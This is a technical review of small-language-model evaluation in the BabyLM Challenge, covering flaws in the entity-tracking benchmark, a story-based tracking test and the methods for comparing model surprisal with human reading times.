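In *Mask and You Shall Receive*, Edman and Fraser (2025) trained a masked model by raising the probability of hiding tokens it was getting wrong and lowering it for those it already predicted well. Standard training hides every token with the same probability. One of their models won the 2025 award for language tasks in the Strict-Small track, averaging 58.3 against 57.3 for the GPT-BERT baseline in the table.

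Entity tracking contributed most of that lead. Summed over the six components of the average, the winner led by a net 6.3 points, 4.2 of them from entity tracking. Without entity tracking, its lead in the average would have been about 0.4 points instead of 1. In 2026 the test is one of seven components, according to Yang and colleagues, so 20 undeserved points on it would raise a model's average by almost 3.

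Edman and Fraser's entity-tracking scores varied more than their BLiMP scores. Across eight variants of their method, each averaged over three training runs, entity-tracking scores ranged from 34.5 to 44.5 and BLiMP scores from 67.7 to 71.4. They also questioned the challenge's overall scoring, because a model they had accidentally trained incorrectly got a higher total than any of the models they had meant to train.

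Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, trained models only on dialogue and then tuned them with rewards. The tuned models did little better than chance on BLiMP, scoring at best 56.36% against 72.16% for the interaction baseline. Yet they beat that baseline on entity tracking, which the paper calls surprising. Models that can hardly tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones are unlikely to be better than the baseline at following objects between boxes.

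### What an untrained model scores

Bylinina found a likely reason for such results while studying masked models at different stages of training. She gave some of her models initial word representations derived from pictures. After about 1,000 training steps, those with a 50,000-token vocabulary scored 17 points higher than the ordinary model on entity tracking. This looked like a discovery, since pictures of objects could conceivably help a model track them.

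She then tested the models before any training. A network with random weights has no information about boxes and should score about 20%, but hers scored about 42%. The score collapsed during training, and the pictures only delayed the collapse by about 1,000 steps. With larger vocabularies, the advantage peaked at only 1.0 and 1.7 points.

The scores by number of operations were also the reverse of what would be expected. Questions with no operations, which a model can answer by copying the starting description, had the lowest scores at every checkpoint. Questions with five operations had the highest. Bylinina attributes both findings to the length of the answers and the frequency of their words, and she excluded entity tracking from her conclusions.

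Suppose, for example, that the three-box story continues with "Remove the bell from Box 1". Box 1 is now empty, so the correct answer is "nothing". An untrained network gives almost the same probability to every token in its vocabulary. With the standard BabyLM vocabulary of 16,384 tokens, that probability is 1/16,384, or 14 bits of surprisal per token. An answer's total surprisal therefore depends only on its number of tokens, including the full stop.

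The last column gives invented but realistic figures for a network that has learned a little English: 1 bit for "the", 4 for "and", 2 for the full stop, 10 for most nouns, 11 for the rarer "bell" and 13 for "nothing".

| Answer | Tokens | Untrained (bits) | Slightly trained (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing. (correct) | 2 | 28 | 15 |
| the bell. | 3 | 42 | 14 |
| the apple. | 3 | 42 | 13 |
| the hat and the apple. | 6 | 84 | 28 |
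| the apple and the key. | 6 | 84 | 28 |

The answer with the lowest total counts as the network's choice. The untrained network picks "nothing" because it is the shortest answer, and gets the item right. The slightly trained network has learned that "the" very often follows "contains", so the extra token adds very little to the total. It picks "the apple" because "apple" is a common noun, and gets the item wrong, so its score drops even though it has learned more English.

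For a question about Box 0 before any operation, the correct answer is "the book and the key", which has six tokens with the full stop. If a random edit creates a wrong answer by dropping the key, that answer, "the book", has only three. The untrained network assigns 84 bits to the correct answer and 42 to the wrong one, so it chooses the wrong one. The slightly trained network assigns 28 and 13 and does the same. Neither network can get this item right, although it requires only copying.

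These two cases would produce Bylinina's reversed order if "nothing" is the right answer more often after five operations than at the start. That is likely, since removing or moving a box's contents empties it.

Bylinina recommends testing every benchmark of this kind on an untrained model, which takes very little work. On her own test of whether a model knows the visual properties of things, untrained models scored between 49% and 51%, where guessing gives 50%. Păpușoi and Nisioi (2025), in *A Comparison of Elementary Baselines for BabyLM*, found another fault by testing very simple systems. The BabyLM software for sentence pairs could give full marks to a system that assigned both sentences exactly the same score.

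### Empty boxes and next-word models

Bylinina tested only masked models, whose pseudo-log-likelihoods are not true probabilities of a text. The example above also applies to next-word models, since they too add up one log-probability per token. The audit in *bind evolution* confirms that next-word models benefit from the same fault.

SecludedCorner had entered a model with a new design that scored 39.55% on entity tracking, compared with 27.82% for a standard transformer trained on the same text. Before relying on the result, SecludedCorner checked all 9,483 items and found that "nothing" is correct whenever it appears among the five answer choices. A model that tends to choose "nothing" therefore gains points without using the story.

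A further check on eleven models altered the stories to test whether the models could tell an empty box from a full one. None could, and their scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.58, where guessing gives 0.5. On items whose answer was not "nothing", every model performed at chance. Without the "nothing" items, the standard transformer's score fell from 27.82% to 19.24%, and the score of the new design, which had seemed much better, also fell to about 19%.

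The log is self-published, and nobody else has repeated the whole audit. In its favour, the author was refuting a result that would have helped their own entry. The numbers also roughly fit Bylinina's. If an untrained model gets every "nothing" item right and guesses the rest, a score of 42% requires "nothing" to be the answer to 27.5% of the items, because 27.5 + 0.2 × 72.5 = 42. Separately, the drop from 39.55% to about 19% is possible only if "nothing" is the answer to at least a quarter of the items. The agreement is only rough because neither source gives the actual share, and the length of the other answers probably matters too.

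The fault affects some models more than others. The standard transformer gained about 9 points from the "nothing" items and the new design about 20, so both the scores and the comparisons between models are unreliable. According to the log, the 2026 leaderboard leaves these items out. The description of *BAM-B0*, another 2026 entry, also mentions filtered entity-tracking predictions. Scores from 2025 therefore cannot be compared with filtered scores from 2026.

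Removing the items does not fully solve the problem, because a short wrong answer still has an advantage over a long correct one. The log also describes a rule based on the last box touched, which solves about 59% of the items in the basic and moved-contents groups.

Another technical fault mattered little. Vaira and colleagues had limited their models to 128 tokens of text at a time. Stories with many operations can exceed that limit, and the software then cuts off the beginning, which contains the starting description. When the researchers repeated the test with 256 tokens, models trained on *Britannica* still did better than those trained on the BabyLM corpus.

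### The U-shaped curves

Charpentier and colleagues plotted scores for the checkpoints participants submitted in 2025. BLiMP scores rose with the amount of training text. Entity-tracking scores in the Strict track appeared to start high, drop and then rise again, and the Strict-Small track showed a weaker form of this pattern. The organisers call this U-shaped scaling, a term from research on tasks where performance gets worse and then better as models grow.

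The bias towards short answers is a good explanation for the first half of the U-shaped curve. An untrained masked model starts at about 42%, and its score falls as it learns which words usually follow which. The timing also fits. At Bylinina's settings, 1,000 steps cover at most 16 million tokens, so the collapse happens within the range of the organisers' checkpoints, which start at one million words. This remains an inference because the curves are averages over many kinds of models.

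The later rise is harder to explain. The models may have started to track objects, or they may have come to prefer "nothing" again for reasons unrelated to the story. If they had learned to track objects, their scores should have improved first on questions with no operations, which can be answered by copying. Bylinina's models still scored lowest on these questions at the end of training. The models in SecludedCorner's audit also did not track objects at the end, but they were trained on only 10 million words, and the U was clearest in the track that allows 100 million. Plotting the scores without the "nothing" items, and separately for each number of operations, would show which explanation is right.

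### What raises the scores

Several studies from 2025 report higher entity-tracking scores after a change in training. They all appeared before the audit, so some of the gains may come from a stronger preference for the right kind of answer.

Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, used a large language model to rewrite texts with shorter sentences and simpler words while keeping most of the content. They trained next-word models with 28 million to 500 million parameters on either the original or the simplified texts. Simpler texts helped with tests of linguistic knowledge, while more complex ones helped with entity tracking and knowledge of the world. The advantage of *Britannica* over the BabyLM corpus is consistent with the entity-tracking result.

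Bölücü and Can (2025), in *A Morpheme-Aware Child-Inspired Language Model*, report a gain of around 40% from a tokenizer that splits words into meaningful parts, such as a stem and an ending. This result needs checking more than the others because a different tokenizer changes the number of tokens in each answer, which can change which answer scores highest even if the model is no better at tracking entities.

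In *RecombiText*, Tampier, Thoma and colleagues (2025) created extra training sentences by recombining similar sentences from a 10-million-word corpus. Their models improved on entity tracking. Charpentier and colleagues report that the method worked when the new sentences made up about half the training text, and that performance fell when they made up most of it. They also list gains from training a model to predict several tokens ahead and from having a larger model grade its stories. Longer training sequences also helped, but only in one type of network.

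The largest gain came from training on the task itself. SecludedCorner built a network of about 28 million parameters that has to pass information between sections of a text through a separate memory, and trained it on 30 million tokens of generated box stories. Over three training runs, the network scored between 93.96% and 94.22% on the basic items and those with moved contents. It scored about 92% on the items that the last-touched-box rule cannot solve. A standard transformer trained on the same stories scored 50.6% overall but 23.2% on those harder items.

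This agrees with Kim and Schuster's result that a T5 network with random starting weights did not learn the task from box texts. It does not show that ordinary text teaches tracking, because the generated stories matched the test's answer statistics and the memory had no effect on natural text. Other researchers cannot check the result because SecludedCorner has not released the model.

### A test with stories

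Because the boxes test is unlike most things people read, *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron) introduces a more natural test. In its short stories, someone tidies a room and moves things such as a key or a postcard between a box, a bag, a basket and a drawer. A program fills templates with names, objects and containers, so the stories are new to the models. The question is where a particular object is at the end, whereas in the boxes test it is what a particular container holds.

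The stories have five levels of complexity:

1. one object in one container;
2. one object that moves between two containers;
3. two objects and three containers;
4. three objects and three containers, with the moves interleaved;
5. four objects and four containers.

In the longer stories, the question can be about any of the objects, which makes it possible to check whether readers simply remember the last thing they read.

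Drożdż and Heilbron recruited 48 native English speakers. Participants had up to 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. They saw only the first four levels, because a pilot study showed that the fourth was already demanding. The researchers excluded anyone who scored below 50% on a task, leaving 41 people for one type of question and 43 for the other.

Even these readers got only 75.3% right when they wrote the location and 79.3% when they chose between two locations. Accuracy fell from 87.2% at the first level to 65.0% at the fourth for written answers, and from 89.0% to 76.0% for choices. Each additional level reduced the odds of a correct answer by about 32%. The position of the object in the story had no reliable effect, so the decline seems to come from the number of things to track.

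### Explicit and implicit questions

In the explicit task, models received the written question with an instruction to reply with one word. In the implicit task, the tester instead compares the probabilities a model assigns to two continuations of the story, in which the person picks up the object from either the right container or a wrong one. This is a forced choice between two options, so guessing gives 50%.

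The task format matters much more for models than for people. OLMo 2 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Its 1-billion-parameter version tuned to follow instructions scored 78.0% on the implicit task and 55.3% on the explicit one, while the human averages were only four points apart.

Tuning improved explicit scores by up to 52.4 points but did not improve implicit scores, and it lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's implicit score from 88.5% to 78.0%. Drożdż and Heilbron conclude that the ability is already present before tuning, and that tuning mainly helps a model express it. Base models performed at or below chance on the explicit task, which makes it close to useless for them. An implicit test is therefore the right choice for small models, but it has to rule out other reasons for preferring the correct continuation.

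The Pythia models are open next-word models of different sizes, all trained on the same text. Their accuracy on the implicit task rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. Drożdż and Heilbron report that models reach human level at 410 million parameters. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, were almost perfect at all five levels. In the boxes test, Kim and colleagues had found clear tracking only in models with at least 7 billion parameters that had been trained on a lot of code.

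The human and model scores are hard to compare directly. People read each story once under time pressure and answered largely from memory, whereas a transformer has access to the whole text. The overall averages also cover different mixes of stories, which puts the models at a disadvantage. Eight of the 18 human trials per task came from the two easiest levels, compared with 100 of the 550 for each model. Another 200 of each model's trials were at the fifth level, which no human attempted.

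### Checking for shortcuts

A model might predict that a key is in a box because keys and boxes often occur together. To rule this out, Drożdż and Heilbron repeated the test, replacing the objects once with invented words such as "pothlard" and "wawed" and once with improbable words such as "volcano", "kidney" and "happiness". Accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the original, even though the models gave the stories with invented words between 10¹⁷ and 10²⁷ times less probability. This is strong evidence that the models do not rely on associations between objects and containers.

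These controls do not rule out shortcuts based on word position, because those work as well with a made-up word like "pothlard" as with a real one like "postcard". The paper lists 11 pairs of continuations for the implicit task, one for each combination of level and object, which makes it possible to test simple rules on them.

| Rule | Pairs solved out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Choose the container named last together with the object | 11 |
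| Choose whichever of the two containers the story mentioned last | 7 |
| Choose the only container the story mentions, and guess if it mentions both | 7 on average |

The third rule works because the wrong container in three of the pairs does not appear in the story. The second rule fails, for example, on a pair from the fourth level. Anna puts a bookmark into a bag, finds a watch in a basket, moves the watch to a drawer, finds a letter there and puts the letter into the bag. The watch is in the drawer, but the bag is the last container mentioned.

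A crude recency rule works on seven of the 11 examples, or 64%. The smallest Pythia model scored lower than that overall, and a model at the human level of 79% scored higher, so the rule probably does not explain the main result. Eleven examples are too few to estimate how often it would work on all 550 items.

The first rule is a bigger problem because it solves all 11 pairs and all 11 examples that the paper gives for the explicit task. As in the basic boxes test, the stories name the object whenever it moves, so a reader can find the last sentence about the watch and ignore everything else. This is still a form of entity tracking, because the reader has to connect the right object with the right container, but it does not require following a chain of changes.

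This may explain much of the gap between the two tests. A model needs only one sentence to say where the watch is, but it has to combine several to list what the bag contains. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama-13B usually named one correct object but rarely the full contents. Drożdż and Heilbron suggest that the earlier requirements reflect the procedural nature of the boxes test.

### Few parameters but a lot of text

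The models in the study's title are small in parameters but not in training text. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens. The Strict corpus of 100 million words is about 195 million tokens at the rate Vaira and colleagues measured, so the 410-million-parameter model had more than 1,500 times as much text. Its result is evidence about how large a network has to be, but does not indicate that a child-sized amount of text is enough.

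The training text of Pythia and OLMo 2 also included computer code. Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge that they cannot say whether the models would have learned to track objects without it. Finding out would require pairs of models trained on the same amount of text, with and without code.

Their implicit test would suit models trained on 10 or 100 million words better than the five-way boxes test does. The two continuations have the same structure and number of words, so neither has an advantage from its length, provided that the tokenizer does not split the names of the containers. An untrained model should score about 50%, and a higher score after training would be much easier to interpret than 42% on the boxes test.

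## How word probabilities are compared with reading times

Reading-time prediction uses human readers as the standard because, unlike the boxes questions, it has no correct answers. Researchers record how long people spend on each word of a text, then run the same text through a language model and calculate the surprisal of each word. If readers spent longer on the words with high surprisal, the model's predictions resemble theirs in at least that respect.

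### Self-paced reading and eye-tracking

In self-paced reading, a reader presses a key to reveal a text on a screen one word at a time, and a computer records the time between key presses. Readers cannot skip ahead, and in the usual version the previous word disappears, so they cannot look back. The experiment produces one time per word for each reader.

In eye-tracking studies, people read ordinary pages of text while a camera follows their eyes. The eyes rest on a word for a moment, called a fixation, and then jump to another. Readers sometimes skip a word or go back to an earlier one, so a single word can have several reading times.

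Suppose someone reads "Box 1 contains the bell". Their eyes rest on "contains" for 210 milliseconds, shift slightly within the word and stay there for another 90, then jump back to "Box" for 150. They return to "contains" for 120 and move on to "the". After reaching the end of the sentence, the reader looks at "contains" again for 100 milliseconds.

| Measure | What it includes | Time for "contains" |
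|---|---|---|
| First fixation | The first time the eyes rest on the word | 210 ms |
| Gaze duration | All fixations on the word before the eyes first leave it | 300 ms |
| Go-past duration | Everything until the eyes first move on to later text, including looks back | 570 ms |
| Total fixation time | All fixations on the word at any point | 520 ms |

Researchers disagree about which reading-time measure is best. Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, concentrate on gaze duration. They expect first fixations to reflect mainly the recognition of the word itself, with little influence from context. Total fixation time can include rereading prompted by later words, which a next-word model has not processed when it calculates the surprisal. Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language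 Models' Size*, chose go-past duration because they thought a look back probably reflects difficulty with the current word.

In both methods, a reader may press the key or move their eyes before they have finished processing a difficult word, so part of the delay appears on the next word. This effect, called spillover, is smaller in eye-tracking than in self-paced reading.

### The main English corpora

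Much of the research on English uses four corpora, which are collections of texts with recorded reading times. Oh, Yue and Schuler used all four.

| Corpus | Method | Readers | Text | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories | Self-paced reading | 181 | 10 stories | 10,245 |
| Dundee | Eye-tracking | 10 | 67 newspaper editorials | 51,501 |
| GECO (Ghent Eye-Tracking Corpus) | Eye-tracking | 14 | Agatha Christie's novel *The Mysterious Affair at Styles* | 56,441 |
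| Provo | Eye-tracking | 84 | 55 short passages from news, science magazines and fiction | 2,746 |

Provo has many readers for each word, so its average reading times are fairly reliable, but it covers few words. Dundee and GECO cover twenty times as many words with far fewer readers, so each reader's habits have more influence on the results. Some of the texts are published works that a model could have seen in training, but Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, found little overlap between five reading corpora and two large training datasets.

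### Surprisal theory

Surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008, holds that the time a reader needs for a word grows in proportion to its surprisal. As a formula:

reading time = a + b × surprisal

Here a is the time that a fully predictable word would take, and b is the number of milliseconds that each bit adds.

Because surprisal is a logarithm, halving a word's probability always adds one bit of surprisal and so, under the theory, the same amount of reading time, however rare the word already is. If b is 3 milliseconds, a drop in probability from 1/2 to 1/4 adds 3 milliseconds, and so does a drop from 1/1,000 to 1/2,000. If reading time depended linearly on probability instead of its logarithm, the first drop would add 500 times as much time as the second.

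The theory is about the reader's own probabilities. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues, 2024) attributes these to a human language model, a set of expectations in the reader's mind that nobody can observe directly. Researchers use a computer model's probabilities instead. A poor match with reading times can mean that the theory is wrong, or that the theory is right but the computer model's probabilities differ from the reader's.

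### Evidence from eleven languages

Most early support for the theory came from native English speakers reading English. Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues tested it in 11 languages from five language families, including Finnish, Hebrew, Korean and Turkish. They used the MECO eye-tracking corpus, in which 29 to 54 native speakers of each language read translations of the same 12 encyclopedia-style articles.

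They calculated surprisal with models of very different sizes. The largest was mGPT, a multilingual model trained on nearly 100 billion words. They also trained two models for each language on Wikipedia text. One used all the text available, from 48 million tokens for Turkish to nearly 2 billion for English. The other used about 30 million tokens, a small amount that is within the range of the BabyLM Challenge.

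Adding mGPT's surprisal to word length and frequency improved the prediction of gaze duration and total fixation time in every language. The smaller models also gave positive results in nearly every test of these two measures, although the results were least robust for models trained on 30 million tokens. This is encouraging for research on small models because it means a model can produce useful surprisals after training on no more words than a child hears.

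Each additional bit of surprisal lengthened gaze duration by 2 to 4 milliseconds in all 11 languages. Nathaniel Smith and Roger Levy had estimated 3.75 milliseconds per bit for English in 2013, using a much simpler language model. The surprisal of the preceding word added 0 to 2 milliseconds per bit, and that of the word before it had no obvious effect.

Before seeing a word, a reader may already have some idea of how hard it will be to predict. Contextual entropy measures this expected difficulty as the average surprisal of all possible next words, weighted by their probabilities. With mGPT, adding entropy to the regression improved the prediction of gaze duration in eight languages, but significantly in only three. Replacing surprisal with entropy usually made the predictions worse.

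The effect of surprisal also depends on how much context the model receives. *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) describes an eye-tracking study in which 45 people read Spanish, with surprisals calculated by mGPT. The standardised effect was 0.073 when the model received the previous 20 words and 0.050 when it received only three. Even with three words, surprisal explained some variation in reading times that word frequency and length did not. Much of surprisal's contribution therefore comes from the last few words, and a small model can learn this kind of pattern.

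### Is the relationship a straight line?

Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues tested the proportional relationship by fitting both straight lines and flexible curves to the data. The flexible curves came out nearly straight, and they did not predict new reading times significantly better than the lines in any language.

Trevor Brothers and Gina Kuperberg argued in 2021 that the relationship is instead sublinear, with each additional bit of surprisal adding less reading time than the one before. Clara Meister and colleagues (2021) and Jacob Hoover and colleagues (2022) argued that it is superlinear, with each bit adding more. Hoover and colleagues saw this most clearly with the best models they examined, such as GPT-3. Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that mGPT may be a weaker model, so the shape of the curve could depend partly on which model supplies the probabilities.

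Each language's data also covered only about 1,500 to 3,000 words, which might be too few to reveal a slight bend. Many researchers use the logarithm of reading time instead of reading time itself. Oh, Yue and Schuler note that this choice assumes a superlinear relationship, because each bit then lengthens reading time by a fixed percentage. In the Spanish study, which used this method, each bit added about 1.3% and each letter in the word added 5% to 6%.

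Timkey and colleagues (2025) describe reading time as increasing roughly linearly with surprisal, which is the safest description for ordinary texts. It may not hold for sentences that mislead the reader.

### The analysis step by step

Studies differ in the details, but most follow the same procedure.

1. Run the text through the model. The tester feeds in the text and records the probability of each token. When a chapter was too long for the model's input limit, Oh, Yue and Schuler kept the second half of the previous stretch of text as context for the next.
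2. Match tokens to words. If the tokenizer has split a word, the tester adds up the surprisals of its pieces.
3. Exclude unsuitable data, such as implausibly fast key presses.
4. Fit a baseline regression. This is a formula that predicts the reading time from simple properties of the word, mainly its length and frequency.
5. Fit the same regression again with surprisal added.
6. Report the gain, meaning how much better the second regression predicts the times.

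"Reading-time fit" means the gain in step 6, not the plain correlation between surprisal and reading time, although papers sometimes report both.

Step 3 removes a lot of data. From Natural Stories, Oh, Yue and Schuler dropped the first and last word of every sentence, all times under 100 or over 3,000 milliseconds, and all readers who answered fewer than four comprehension questions correctly. From the eye-tracking corpora, they dropped words that the reader skipped, words that followed a jump of more than four words, and words at the edges of lines, screens and sentences. They analysed about half of each corpus and kept the rest for later tests. Half of the Dundee Corpus is about 257,500 readings of a word (10 readers times 51,501 words, divided by two), but only 98,115 remained after the exclusions.

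How researchers treat skipped words can affect the results. Oh, Yue and Schuler left them out, while Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues counted their reading time as zero. If readers tend to skip predictable words, counting skipped words as zero produces a stronger link between surprisal and reading time than leaving them out.

The baseline in step 4 is there because long and rare words take longer to read whatever the context. They also tend to have high surprisal, so without a baseline a model would score well just for finding long and rare words improbable. Most baselines also include the length and frequency of the preceding word, to allow for spillover. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), a study of Chinese reading, uses the following pair of formulas, with further terms that allow for differences between readers:

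- Baseline: time = a + b₁ × length + b₂ × frequency + b₃ × preceding length + b₄ × preceding frequency
- With surprisal: the same, + b₅ × surprisal + b₆ × preceding surprisal

The computer chooses the weights (a and the b's) that fit the data best, separately for each formula.

Studies use many variations on this pair. *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (2026) includes two preceding words and the word's position in the document. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) adds only the current word's surprisal in the final step, so its gain excludes any effect of the preceding words' surprisal. Oh, Yue and Schuler left out the preceding words because including them can prevent the regression software from reaching a solution.

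For step 6, many researchers use the log-likelihood. For each word, a regression gives a bell curve of plausible reading times around its prediction. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the height of this curve at the time the reader actually took, so it is higher when the prediction was closer. The gain is the average difference per word between the two regressions:

gain = average of (log-likelihood with surprisal − log-likelihood of the baseline)

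Adding terms to a regression never worsens its fit to the data it was fitted on, even if the terms are useless. Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues therefore used ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the words into ten parts, fitted the regressions on nine, measured the gain on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. A useless predictor then produces a gain of about zero or slightly below.

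The other common way to express the gain is as explained variance. The variance of the reading times measures how widely they are spread around their average, and a regression explains a percentage of it. The gain is then the number of percentage points that surprisal adds.

### A worked example

Invented figures show why a correlation and a gain can look so different. Suppose that in some set of reading data:

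- surprisal and reading time have a correlation of 0.30;
- frequency and reading time have a correlation of −0.35, because people read common words faster;
- surprisal and frequency have a correlation of −0.60, because common words are less surprising.

The square of a quantity's correlation with reading times is the share of their variance that it explains on its own. Frequency explains 0.35² = 12.25% and surprisal explains 0.30² = 9%. The two overlap, so together they explain much less than the sum, 21.25%.

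To find out what surprisal adds, start with the correlation that it would have with reading time if its only connection were through frequency. That is 0.60 × 0.35 = 0.21. The actual correlation is 0.30, which leaves 0.09. The rest of the calculation allows for the part of surprisal that frequency already accounts for:

added variance = 0.09² ÷ (1 − 0.60²) = 0.0081 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 0.0127

Surprisal therefore adds about 1.3 percentage points, and the two predictors together explain about 13.5% of the variance. Expressed as a log-likelihood with natural logarithms, the gain is about 0.007 per word. Nothing is wrong with the model or the data. The gain is small despite the correlation of 0.30 because frequency also explains 7.7 of the 9 percentage points that surprisal explains alone.

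The gain also depends on how strongly a model's surprisals correlate with word frequency. In the table, this correlation varies while the other two stay the same.

| Size of the correlation between surprisal and frequency | Variance that surprisal adds |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.1 points |
| 0.60 | 1.3 points |
| 0.70 | 0.6 points |

Three models with an identical correlation of 0.30 with reading time would therefore get quite different scores.

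If a program computed surprisal from word frequency alone, ignoring context, its surprisals would have a correlation of 0.35 with reading time. The language model's correlation is 0.30, so the program would be the better model of human reading by this measure. But its surprisals would not improve the predictions of a baseline that already includes frequency.

Even an untrained network's surprisals could correlate positively with reading times, although they reflect only the number of pieces in each word. Oh, Yue and Schuler found that the Pythia models, before any training, assigned the highest surprisal to the rarest words because the tokenizer had split them into more pieces. Rare words also take longer to read. A baseline with word length and frequency should remove most of this accidental agreement, so the gain is a safer measure than the correlation for models early in training.

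### The BabyLM reading task

The reading test in the BabyLM Challenge uses a dataset that Andrea de Varda, Marco Marelli and Simona Amenta published in 2023. It pairs measurements of how predictable people find the words in 205 English sentences with existing reading times and recordings of brain activity. The BabyLM organisers use the reading times, from both self-paced reading and eye-tracking.

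The published descriptions of the score differ, so it is not obvious what the score is. Charpentier and colleagues write that they correlate a word's surprisal with the time a person took to read it or spent looking at it, and that a higher correlation means a more human-like model. Ulm, Du and Snæbjarnarson (2025) ran the organisers' 2025 software on their own models. In *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling*, they say that its reading and eye-tracking figures are the additional percentage of variance explained, as in the worked example.

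The size of the scores suggests that they measure added variance. The models of Ulm and colleagues scored about 1.8% on self-paced reading and 3.9% on eye-tracking, or 0.018 and 0.039 as proportions. These fall within the range of roughly 0 to 0.08 that Charpentier and colleagues show for the 2025 entries. Correlations this low would be implausible, because long and rare words have higher surprisal and take longer to read. Even a program that only counted words should get a correlation well above 0.04.

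A leaderboard score of 0.04 means that surprisal explains an additional 4% of the variance in reading times. If the score were a correlation, surprisal would explain only 0.04² = 0.16% of the variance, or 1/25 as much.

### Scores of small models

Ulm and colleagues trained networks of about 100 million parameters on a modified BabyLM corpus of roughly 100 million words, so both the models and the corpus are small. They tested whether mixing in text generated by one of these models helps. Some of this text came from ordinary sampling and the rest from contrastive decoding, which favours words that get a high probability from a better model but not from a worse one. The figures are averages over ten training runs.

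| Training text | Self-paced reading (% added variance) | Eye-tracking (% added variance) |
|---|---|---|
| Original corpus only | 1.76 | 3.85 |
| With ordinary generated text | 1.91 | 4.31 |
| With text from contrastive decoding | 1.79 | 4.42 |

The improvements in eye-tracking are statistically significant, but those in self-paced reading are not. The paper's overall average uses relative changes, which make these improvements look larger. The rise from 3.85 to 4.42 is a 15% improvement, while a rise of 0.69 points on BLiMP is a 1% improvement.

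All of these scores are slightly inflated, because Ulm and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 500 steps and used the best one for each test. A single checkpoint selected for its general performance scored 1.44 and 3.51. Choosing the best checkpoint for each test is an acceptable way to estimate the best score a training method could reach, but the results are not comparable with a leaderboard entry, which uses one final model for all the tests.

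Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between the amount of training text and the reading scores in the checkpoints of the 2025 entries, unlike for BLiMP. This is surprising because Oh, Yue and Schuler found that the Pythia models' fit to reading times improved until about training step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens, and then worsened for reasons connected with rare words. The organisers' GPT-BERT baseline for the Strict track stops at about 1.6 billion tokens, so a reading score in that track would still be rising at the end of training if BabyLM models behaved like the Pythia models.

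The curves may be flat for several reasons. The averages combine many kinds of models, so an improvement in some could hide a decline in others. Repeated passes over the same 100 million words may also teach a model less about predictability than the same number of tokens of new text. The test may also be too small to show gradual improvement.

### How to interpret such small numbers

Predictability may account for more of what happens when people read than a score of 4% suggests, because the score excludes everything that surprisal shares with the baseline. In the worked example, that shared part was most of surprisal's explanatory power. The added variance is therefore a cautious estimate of the role of surprisal, while the square of the plain correlation is a generous one. Statistical analysis cannot determine how to divide the shared part. If people read common words quickly because those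 words are predictable in most contexts, some of the effect attributed to frequency is due to predictability.

Much larger models also produce small gains. With mGPT, Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues found log-likelihood gains of 0.012 to 0.040 per word for gaze duration. If the regression errors follow a bell curve, surprisal explained about 2.4% to 7.7% of the variance that the baseline had left unexplained. These figures are not strictly comparable with BabyLM scores because they come from other texts and include the surprisal of two preceding words, and because the researchers averaged the times over all readers before fitting the regressions. But they suggest that a few percent is normal for this kind of test and does not mean that small models have failed.

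One person's reading time for a single word depends partly on tiredness, eye position and chance, which no language model can predict. Averaging over many readers removes much of this noise, so the same surprisals explain a much larger percentage of the remaining variation. The percentage is therefore hard to judge without the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach on the data.

Small differences between models are also uncertain because the test contains so few sentences. If the 205 sentences have about ten words each, the score comes from roughly 2,000 words. For a model that truly explains an extra 2% of variance, chance alone could produce a measured score between about 1% and 3.4%. The uncertainty is smaller when two models are compared on the same words, since an unusual set of sentences affects both. Ulm and colleagues used such a paired test and found no reliable difference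 on self-paced reading between their two kinds of generated text. A leaderboard that lists one figure per model doesn't show whether the differences are reliable.

Reading scores also have limited influence on the human-likeness score because they span a narrow range. In 2025 the organisers used four measures of human likeness. If these counted equally, a model that went from the bottom of the reading range to the top would gain 8 points on the reading test but only 2 on the average. In the Strict-Small track, the winner for human likeness scored 31.5 on human likeness, and the winner for language tasks scored 8.4. Reading times can explain very little of that gap, and Charpentier and colleagues attribute the high score partly to the test of the order in which models learn words. With only two measures left in 2026, the reading test can change the average by at most about 4 points, so the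 word-learning test can still easily decide the ranking.

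## Why better language models can predict reading times worse

The largest language models are far better than smaller ones at predicting text, but often worse at predicting how long people take to read it. Until about 2022, most studies found that models with more accurate probabilities predicted reading times better, as expected if reading time grows with surprisal. The later results make small models' reading scores harder to interpret, because a model can match readers either by having learned what they know or by lacking knowledge that they also lack.

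### Perplexity and reading-time fit

The usual measure of how well a model predicts text is perplexity. The tester averages the surprisal of all the tokens in a text and raises 2 to the power of that average:

perplexity = 2^(average surprisal in bits)

A model with an average surprisal of 5 bits per token has a perplexity of 2⁵ = 32, so it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity also depends on the text: a 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 has a perplexity of 31.5 on encyclopedia-style Chinese passages and 60.9 on a Chinese detective novel. The perplexities of models with different tokenizers are hard to compare because they are averaged over different units.

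Adam Goodkind and Klinton Bicknell reported in 2018 that language models predicted reading times better as their perplexity fell, and that the relationship was linear. In *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models for Human Real-Time Comprehension Behavior* (2020), Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues tested more than two dozen models, varying the type of network and the amount of training text separately. Models with lower perplexity generally predicted reading times better, but the type of network also mattered.

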